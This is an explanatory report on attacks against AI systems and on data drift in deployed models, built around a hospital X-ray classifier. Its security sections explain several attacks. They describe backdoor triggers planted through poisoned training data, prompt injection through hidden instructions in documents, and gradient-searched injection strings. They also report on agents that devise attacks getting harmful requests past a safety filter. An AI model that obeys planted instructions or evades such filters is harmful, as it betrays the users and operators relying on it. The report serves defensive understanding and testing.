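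In a physical-world attack, the attacker can't set pixel values and has to change the object in front of the camera, for example by adding a printed pattern to a road sign or a pair of spectacles. The pattern must keep working as the distance, angle and light vary. The attacker therefore maximises the average loss over many simulated views instead of the loss on one image, and usually has to accept a pattern that people can see. A comparable attack in radiology might use a small piece of metal taped under a patient's gown, though a radiographer would probably notice it.

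Visible changes make it difficult to define what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues point out that sunglasses also make facial recognition harder, and people wear them for ordinary reasons. A provider has to decide in advance whether to treat such a case as an attack or as a limit on the product's intended use, because its incident records will depend on that decision.

### Poisoning and backdoors

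Poisoning happens earlier, while the provider is collecting data or building the model. The crudest form is to add wrong labels at random. This makes the model worse in general, so the provider has a good chance of noticing when testing it.

A backdoor is much harder to find. Suppose an attacker adds X-rays to the training data that show a collapsed lung but are labeled "healthy" and have a small bright square in one corner. Because only these images have the square, the model learns to associate it with the "healthy" label. The trained classifier works normally except on X-rays with the square, which it doesn't flag. Like the chest drain, the square is correlated with a label in the training data, but here the attacker created the correlation deliberately.

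A doctor who reads the training images a second time would catch these wrong labels, because the lungs are visibly collapsed. But NIST's attack taxonomy also includes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates only the images and every label is correct, so checking the labels finds no errors.

The weights can also come from an attacker. Few companies train an image model from scratch. The X-ray company might download a network that another organisation trained on millions of photographs, then train it further on X-rays, a step developers call fine-tuning. Whoever supplied the network could have planted a backdoor in it, and fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor. A model file can also contain conventional malware, as code that runs when an engineer opens the file.

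Published lists of attacks on AI systems differ. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts known attacks into eleven types and compares them with NIST's taxonomy and with ATLAS, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to its comparison, ATLAS includes malicious code in model files but NIST's report does not, and neither includes adversarial fine-tuning, where someone trains a model further to undo its safeguards. NIST's report also lists model poisoning under three numbers, depending on the kind of system and the attacker's aim. A provider that uses only one list will therefore overlook some attacks and may count others several times.

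The largest experiment on how much training data an attacker has to control is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study of language models by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It tested researchers' general assumption that the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models are fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

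The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

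The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

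These results cover only gibberish and, in a separate test, a sudden switch from English to German. Both are easy to plant and measure, and a subtler backdoor might take more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors planted at this early stage survive the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards. There is also no reason to assume that the figure of 250 applies to X-rays. Providers can still conclude from the study that a low percentage of suspect data is not reassuring by itself, and that buying more clean data may not dilute an attack.

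### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow the operator's part of the sequence, but nothing in its computation prevents it from following a sentence in a document. Prompt injection exploits this. If a hospital uses a language model to sort referral letters by urgency, someone could add an instruction to mark the case as routine to a letter, hidden in white type on a white background. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, consider this indirect form especially dangerous because the system silently takes in text from outside sources. They also reviewed 35 research papers that apply language models to transport, where the AI Act treats many uses as high-risk, and found that only one included even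 a partial assessment of vulnerabilities.

Many injections are plain sentences that a person has written. Others come from a search much like the one for adversarial images. The attacker chooses a target output made up of tokens t₁, t₂, …, and looks for a short string z that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

−[log p(t₁ | c, z) + log p(t₂ | c, z, t₁) + …].

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each next token, and c is the rest of the text before it. The sum is small when the target output is likely. The gradient helps less than it does with images because words, unlike pixel brightness, can't be changed by small amounts. Attackers use the gradient to pick promising replacements and then test them.

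Developers have trained some models, such as Meta-SecAlign-70B, to ignore instructions in untrusted text. *Claudini* (2026), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Imperial College London and other institutions, tested attacks designed to make this model output the single word "Hacked" in 50 test cases. The best earlier automated method succeeded in 82% of the cases, and a new one in all 50. The attacks needed the model's weights, so the result applies most directly to products built on openly available models.

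*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tested attacks on agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other software. An automated search developed attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running on three different models. With one attempt per test case, the attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest earlier search method. The average was above 74% for both agents in one of the three test scenarios and much lower in another. A single success rate for prompt injection is therefore of little use to a customer unless the supplier also describes the test.

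Models that accept pictures as well as text inherit the weaknesses of image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports gradient attacks on the images given to two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's accuracy fell less than LLaVA's but started lower. A buyer who compared only the size of the drop could therefore choose the model that makes more errors on unaltered images.

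### Why ordinary release tests miss these attacks

A release test usually measures clean accuracy, the average accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with. Robust accuracy, which measures resistance to evasion, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly both in their original form and under every permitted change. It can't exceed clean accuracy, but it can be as low as zero even when clean accuracy is high.

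The linear classifier shows how much clean and robust accuracy can differ. Suppose that images with a collapsed lung score 2 on average, that healthy ones score −2, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier then mislabels about 3 images in 100,000, which gives a clean accuracy of 99.997%. But an attacker can move any score by 3.9, so a correct label is safe only if the original score was more than 3.9 away from zero. About 5 images in 100,000 meet that condition, so robust accuracy is practically zero.

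A backdoored model passes testing because the test set does not contain the trigger. The attacker also has a strong incentive to keep performance high on ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, even when the input contained a very similar phrase. A provider also can't find the trigger by trying every possibility. Even a square of 4 × 4 pixels with 256 grey levels can take about 3 × 10³⁸ forms, not counting its possible positions in the image.

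Testers can check a model for weaknesses to evasion by attacking it as part of the release test. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the tester didn't search well enough. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a common set of attacks on more than 50 defended models in 2020 and found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points. Many of the original tests had used attacks that took no account of how the defence worked. An adaptive attack, which the tester designs with the defence in mind, is a much fairer test, but it takes skill and has to be redone for each defence.

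### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to include attacks in the training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2018. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over the weights: average of [maximum over permitted d of L(f(x + d), y)].

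In adversarial training, the program uses the model's current weights to compute an attack on each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image. With a ten-step attack, each weight update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. The attack used during training finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss being reduced may be lower than the true worst case. The provider can estimate the resulting robustness only by attacking the finished model, and that estimate is uncertain. The training also protects mainly against the kind of change it used. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that subjected 16 models to nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick whichever type worked best, accuracy fell below random guessing.

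Most published figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. The results for the most robust entry on each benchmark are below.

| Benchmark | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
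|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one in four attacked photographs. The accuracy figures under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which suggests that progress on these benchmarks has slowed or that researchers have moved to other problems. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10 and cites evidence that scaling up adversarial training is a very inefficient way to improve it. Still, 100% accuracy is not a realistic goal. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90% as models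 and data grow, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too.

Hardening can still make a large difference when a model starts with no resistance to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that adversarial training raised a vision-language model's score from 0% to 60% on a visual reasoning test under attack.

Hardening lowers a model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, which affects every user, every day. Bunzel compared each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design and found that this accuracy fell by between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. No equivalent figure exists for the X-ray classifier, but if its specificity fell by eight points, from 90% to 82%, false alarms across the 40 hospitals would rise from 1,900 to 3,420 a month. The company would have to decide whether protection against attacks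 that might never happen justified the extra 1,520 alarms. If only hospital staff can reach the product, the company might reasonably spend the money on protecting the image archive instead. A company whose product checks identity documents uploaded by strangers would have a much stronger case for hardening.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given image. The proof also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

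The cheapest certificates rely on a number called the Lipschitz constant. A score s has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by a distance r never changes the score by more than K × r. If the classifier decides by whether the score is above zero, no change smaller than

|s(x)| / K

can reverse its answer. For the linear classifier, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel, K is the sum of the sizes of all the weights: 50,176 × 0.01, or about 502. An image with a score of 2 therefore has a certificate of 2/502, which is almost exactly one grey level. The attack that succeeded above used two.

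An engineer can get a value of K for a deep network by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the result is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers might double a change, K exceeds a million and the certificates cover almost no change to the input. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can amplify a change, and train them to give scores well away from zero. Certifying a result then takes no more computation than running the model once.

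Brau and colleagues compare this with two other approaches. In formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, a program takes the network and the permitted changes and searches for a proof of robustness or a counterexample. A complete search is impractical for networks of useful size. Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. It works with any model, but it multiplies the computation required, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

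Certified models have improved but remain well behind ordinary ones. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, their best model was 92.7% accurate, and for 81.7% of the test images it was both correct and certified against changes of size 36/255. On ImageNet, the figures were 57.0% and 41.2%. For changes of size 1, a separately trained ImageNet model was certified on only 22.4% of images.

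These sizes are not comparable with the limits in the table above, because Hu and colleagues measure the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), not the largest change to a single pixel. Spread evenly over a grey image of 50,176 pixels, a total length of 36/255 is about a sixth of one grey level per pixel. The attack on the linear classifier had a total length of about 1.76, twelve times as large. The proof is therefore absolute but applies only to very small changes.

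A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the classifier misses a collapsed lung, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss it in all slightly different versions of the image. The certificate doesn't protect against a backdoor either, because a trigger such as a bright square in the corner is usually a far larger change than the certificate covers. For now, such certificates are mostly unavailable for language models. Attention, the central component of these models, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no network of this type with certificates comparable to those for image models.

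Even robustness proofs need checking against the actual product, because they usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found cases where a formally verified certifier issued a certificate but the rounded network still changed its answer. An attacker who controlled the weights could produce false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray also presents a method that accounts for rounding, but a company that buys a model with its certificates would need to know which method the supplier used.

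### AI systems that devise new attacks

Until recently, developing a new attack took expertise and time. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured how far AI agents could replace experts. They gave agents the paper and code for 51 implementations of published image defences, along with 24 simplified versions written for teaching. The most successful agent on the published defences broke 21% of them. Another broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the published ones, apparently because research code is much messier.

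A year later, agents were writing new attack algorithms. For *Claudini*, researchers gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 known attacks on language models and a program that scored new ones. The agent proposed an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times per run. In one run, its sixth attempt beat the best of 25 earlier methods, which the researchers had tuned with conventional software. This run also produced the perfect score against Meta-SecAlign, though the agent had developed the method on three unrelated models and a different task. In another run, agents attacked an OpenAI filter that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Their best algorithm got 80% of a set of dangerous requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

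The agents mostly recombined parts of known attacks and adjusted their settings, and rarely produced new ideas. When the researchers withheld most of the library, the agents did much worse, even with internet access. The results are evidence that stronger versions of known attacks can now appear within days, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will soon find whole new classes of attack, as prompt injection was when it was first discovered. Newer models may do better, and the researchers suspect that their set-up held the agent back by making it run every attack to the end before changing anything.

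In a standard, a requirement to test for evasion will still make sense after an agent invents a better evasion algorithm, but a pass mark based on a fixed set of attacks may not. *Claudini* recommends automated attack search as the minimum test for any new defence. The X-ray company could run such a search on its classifier before release and repeat it whenever noticeably better agents become available.

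## How data drift arises and why it can go unnoticed

Data drift can arise without an attacker. Researchers sort it into three types, depending on which part of the relationship between images and correct answers has changed.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x be an X-ray and y the right answer, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Their joint distribution p(x, y) splits in two equivalent ways:

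p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

In the first, p(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and p(y | x) is the chance that an image of that kind shows a collapsed lung. In the second, p(y) describes how common collapsed lungs are, and p(x | y) describes what images with and without one look like. Write p for the test data and q for the hospitals' current work. In each type of drift, one factor changes and the other stays the same, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out:

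- covariate shift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes q(x) p(y | x)
- label shift: p(y) p(x | y) becomes q(y) p(x | y)
- concept drift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes p(x) q(y | x).

The new scanners at ten hospitals cause covariate shift because they change the images but not the correct answers. A perfect classifier would be unaffected, but the real one loses sensitivity because it saw few such images in training.

As an example of label shift, suppose that collapsed lungs rise from 5% to 10% of images but look the same as before. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity don't change, because each is measured within a single class. But the classifier now misses 200 cases a month instead of 100, and half of its flags are correct instead of about a third.

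Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study*, followed a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays at 12 hospitals in Minnesota. In its first week, 20.4% of the images came from patients with the disease, compared with 4.8% in weeks 8 to 19. The researchers selected images differently in the two periods, which may explain part of the fall. The classifier's AUROC was 0.70 in both periods. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so a steady AUROC is no evidence that label shift is absent.

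Concept drift would occur if new guidance told doctors to leave very small air leaks alone. The right answer for some images would change from 1 to 0, though the images would look the same. A study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates how much a definition can matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared one model's predictions for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions. Depending on the definition, between 1.2% and 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. No definition changed during the study, but a hospital that switched definitions could see a difference of this size with the same model and patients.

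Real changes often mix the types. If collapsed lungs become more common because a hospital has opened a trauma unit, more of the images will also show broken ribs. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that researchers have criticised pure covariate and label shift as insufficient for common tasks. He studies a broader class in which the ratio q(x, y) / p(x, y) is the product of two factors, one depending only on the image and the other only on the answer. Covariate shift and label shift are special cases in which one factor is constant.

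The provider may not be able to tell from images without diagnoses which type of drift has occurred. Suppose it sees only that the share of flagged images has risen from 14% to 18%. Label shift would explain this if 10% of patients now had a collapsed lung, which would mean 2,000 cases and 200 misses a month. Covariate shift would explain it equally well if flagged and unflagged images were still as likely as before to show a collapsed lung (32% and 0.6%, respectively). There would then be only about 1,250 cases and about 95 misses a month. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish the two types from such data alone.

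The provider therefore has to consider whether the input causes the answer or the reverse. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) associates the second factorisation with problems where the answer causes the input, as a disease affects how an X-ray looks. The first factorisation suits problems where the input causes the answer, as a borrower's income affects repayment. So label shift is a natural first guess when a disease becomes more common, and covariate shift when a lender starts to attract different customers.

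### What hides a loss of performance

Ground truth is the most direct evidence that performance has dropped, but it often arrives late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of models that predict death or a second cancer, which may take a long time to appear. Some outcomes never reach the provider, because a patient moves away or a hospital doesn't share its records. Software can provide labels sooner by extracting diagnoses from written reports, but in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) warn that drift can affect these automatic labels too.

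Averages can also hide changes. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They used a model that detects 14 conditions. Its average AUROC barely changed during the first wave, although a statistical test detected drift in the inputs. When they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average measures changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual conditions changed more.

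A steady average may also mean that the model still performs well despite the drift. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, distinguish between shifts that a test can detect, shifts that affect information the classifier uses, and shifts that make its answers worse. For example, a new hospital logo in the corner of every X-ray might be easy to detect but harmless.

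### A silent failure in numbers

A silent failure is a loss of performance that does not show up in any monitored quantity. Suppose the provider monitors only the share of images flagged, which it can calculate from logs without any diagnoses. An update to the scanners' image-processing software then blurs fine detail, including the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% at all 40 hospitals, so the classifier misses 250 cases a month instead of 100.

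Let r be the share of images flagged, π the share that show a collapsed lung, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Then

r = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c).

Before the update, the flag rate r was 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14%. Afterwards it was 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 13.25%. Sensitivity fell by 15 percentage points, but r fell by only three-quarters of a point because few patients have the condition. An average hospital now gets about 66 flags a month instead of 70, and chance commonly moves that number by about eight. A provider that pooled the logs of all 40 hospitals might notice the change, because it would see 150 fewer flags a month, about three times the usual random variation.

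But the blurring could also make some skin folds look more like the edge of a lung. If this causes 150 more false alarms a month, specificity falls to about 89.2% and the total number of flags returns to 2,800.

| Per month, 20,000 images | Before | Sensitivity falls | Specificity slips too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 89.2% |
| Missed cases | 100 | 250 | 250 |
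| False alarms | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,050 |
| Images flagged | 2,800 (14%) | 2,650 (13.25%) | 2,800 (14%) |
| Correct answers overall | 90% | 89.25% | 88.5% |

The share of images flagged stays the same whenever π times the fall in sensitivity equals (1 − π) times the fall in specificity. If 5% of images show a collapsed lung (π = 5%), a fall of one point in specificity offsets a fall of 19 points in sensitivity. A change in the patients can also offset a fall in sensitivity. If specificity stays at 90% but collapsed lungs rise to about 6.2% of images, the classifier again flags 14%, and it misses about 308 cases.

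The failure goes unnoticed only because of what the provider chose to monitor. The provider could detect it by using diagnoses for the unflagged images to calculate sensitivity. Calculating overall accuracy instead would show a drop of only 1.5 points, because 95% of the images show no collapsed lung.

### When the model affects its own labels

Even diagnoses can mislead if they depend on what the model flagged. Small collapsed lungs sometimes heal on their own, so a case the model misses may never be diagnosed. Suppose doctors confirm all 750 flagged cases, but only 100 of the 250 missed ones enter the records. The recorded sensitivity is then 750 / 850, or 88%, when the true figure is 75%.

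A model that predicts a future event can appear less accurate than it is when people act on its warnings and prevent the event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure holds, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40% below the true value, although its predictions were as good as before. A provider that trusted the measurement might withdraw an effective model.

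Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates what would have happened without the model. The correction recovered the true figures in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both treatment and outcome, an assumption they call untestable.

### The Epic sepsis model and other cases

In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 38,455 hospital stays, later found an AUROC of 0.63, far below Epic's figure. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

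Flaws in the original model explain this apparent drift better than a change in the data does. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model did badly partly because it generalised poorly to other hospitals and used antibiotics as a predictor, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. The developer had also defined sepsis by billing codes, which a researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* considered imprecise. The model had probably never performed well by the doctors' definition, so it could have failed without any drift.

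COVID-19 caused data drift in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but the share who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The drift was easy to notice, but its effect on accuracy was unclear. The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

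Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, the 2026 study found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. However, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more patients than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

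The researchers' definition of sepsis also required that doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt them to do this, which could make the new model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of five models that predict risk in heart surgery. The study used British data from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence that the models' performance worsened over time. Shorter studies have often found no decline. Sun and colleagues saw none over 19 weeks, and Dutta and colleagues saw none over less than six months, but such short periods provide little evidence about performance over several years.

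Some drift does no harm because the model barely uses the affected input. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. Its monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of a blood test for the enzyme LDH. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) notes that the same shift in a more important input could have affected the predictions.

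### Suppliers that change the model underneath

Products built on general-purpose language models can get worse when the supplier updates the model. Suppose the X-ray company starts using another firm's language model to summarise referral letters, and the company's own classifier ranks urgency from the summaries. The supplier then updates its model and the summaries get shorter. This is data drift for the classifier, because its inputs have changed, though strictly not for the language model, which still receives the same kind of letters.

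In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out that a supplier can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for example by revising hidden instructions or sending requests to a different model. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Five documented a way for customers to request one fixed version, but none of the nine published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety evaluation.

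The best evidence on how often such changes happen comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025). For more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which suppliers offer particular models, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for sudden jumps well outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, nearly all in models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

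The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and no supplier confirmed a change. It can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, so some of the changes it detected may have made no practical difference.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to a model service. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked xAI's model Grok 4 to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the public website, the average score the model gave rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, with no documented change of version. Through the programming interface, the average stayed at 25, so a company that tested only that interface would have missed the change. Silent updates are the best documented of the newer forms of drift, although there are still few measurements of the harm they do to products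 built on these models.

### AI-generated material in the input

Hospitals increasingly use AI to write clinical notes, which other models use as input. The style and length of the notes may change first. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of tools that listen to consultations and draft the notes, describes one study in which notes became shorter and another in which doctors added more text than they did with human scribes. Either change causes covariate shift for a model trained on older notes, but knowing that a hospital has bought such a tool is not enough to predict the direction of the shift.

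AI-written notes can also introduce errors. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added synthetic AI content to real patient records from before the era of language models. Some of this content cautiously suggested diagnoses that the records didn't support. Other models included these diagnoses in their summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect them. The experiment shows how such errors could spread, but doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

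Detectors of AI-written text are exposed to data drift because each new language model changes the text they have to classify. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector that was nearly perfect on older models. After the release of GPT 5.4, it classified only 34% of that model's output as wholly or partly AI-written.

Retraining on AI-generated data creates a different problem, because rare findings can disappear from the training set. If a finding appears in one of every 1,000 real images, a generator that reproduces this rate exactly still has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of producing no example in a set of 1,000 images. A model trained only on that set can't learn the finding, and neither can later models trained only on its output. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studied medical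 models repeatedly trained on their own output and found that their diagnostic reliability declined. The researchers recommend keeping authentic clinical data in every round of retraining. How much AI-generated material medical training sets already contain is mostly conjecture.

### Reference documents that go out of date

Many language-model products look up documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If a hospital revises its guideline on chest drains, the right answer to the same question changes, which is concept drift. The system may still find the old guideline, because retrieval usually ranks passages by similarity of meaning and the old and new versions differ by perhaps one number.

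*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested this on software facts that had changed, such as renamed functions and new version numbers. Ordinary retrieval had accuracies between 0.20 and 0.47 across four benchmarks. A system that recorded which new fact replaced each old one scored between 0.95 and 1.00. The researchers built that system themselves and designed the tests around changed facts, so the gap is probably much smaller in everyday use.

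*Still Fresh?* (2026) found far less trouble when it examined how a real collection of programming documents had changed by October 2025. For 202 of 203 questions, the newer collection still contained documents that supported the answer, often because the relevant code had moved to another project. But the study tested whether the collection still supported the original answers, whereas a hospital needs to know whether those answers are still right. *RAGStress* (2026) lists mistyped figures, contradictory sources and irrelevant clutter as other ways in which document collections degrade, though it tests them with artificial errors. The mechanism is well established, but there is little evidence on how often it harms users.

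### People who adapt

People change their behaviour once they know, or guess, what a decision depends on. A CV-screening model might learn that a carefully tailored cover letter signals a strong applicant. When everyone has a writing assistant, the same letter is much weaker evidence of a strong applicant. The right answer for the same input has changed, so this too is concept drift.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for jobs. After the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, their letters became more closely tailored to the job advertisements. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories.

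These human employers adjusted immediately. A frozen screening model would presumably have kept rewarding tailored letters until someone retrained it, though the study didn't test one. The effect may also differ in other settings. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites evidence that AI assistance can improve or impair hiring decisions, depending on whose applications it changes. There is good evidence that people adapt, but the resulting loss of accuracy in deployed screening products remains largely unmeasured.

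### Models that reshape their own data

A model's decisions can also change what it is meant to predict. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to deployment. When a provider deploys a model with weights θ₁, the resulting data follow a distribution D(θ₁). The provider collects these data and retrains the model, obtaining weights θ₂ that suit them. But deploying θ₂ changes the distribution to D(θ₂), so the new model may already be out of date.

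Suppose a simple model predicts what share of a ward's patients will deteriorate. Without any warning, 20% would deteriorate. Staff take more care when the prediction is high, so the actual share falls to 20% minus half the predicted share. The first model predicts 20%, and 10% deteriorate. The provider retrains it to predict 10%, staff take less care, and 15% deteriorate. Further retraining produces predictions of 15% and then 12.5%, and the predictions eventually settle at about 13.3%. The model is then "performatively stable", meaning that retraining it on the data that results from its use would leave it unchanged.

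Retraining doesn't always make the predictions settle. If the staff's response were twice as strong, the actual share would be 20% minus the full predicted share, and the predictions would alternate between 20% and zero forever. Each round of retraining also takes time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. A medical device company would deploy far fewer new models because it has to verify every version.

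A model used to approve loans can create a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that the lender later has repayment data only for the loans it approved. If the model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one town, the training data will lack the repayment records that could correct the error. This follows from how lending works, but evidence for the wider claim that prediction models change whole populations, and then fail because of it, comes mostly from theory and simulation.

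A model can also do harm without losing accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that a certain kind of patient won't survive intensive care, and doctors therefore withhold treatment that would have worked. The patients die, so the prediction is recorded as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses the conditions under which this happens. It also finds that a model may become worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients because its use has helped patients.

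## Monitoring a deployed system for drift

To monitor a system for drift, a provider compares recent data with data from a period when the system worked well, and investigates any difference larger than chance would explain. The provider has to choose the earlier data, the quantity to compare, a statistical test, and the threshold for an alarm. The X-ray company watched only the share of images flagged, so it missed the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% after the blurring. That share stayed at 14%, and would have dropped only to 13.25% if specificity had held steady.

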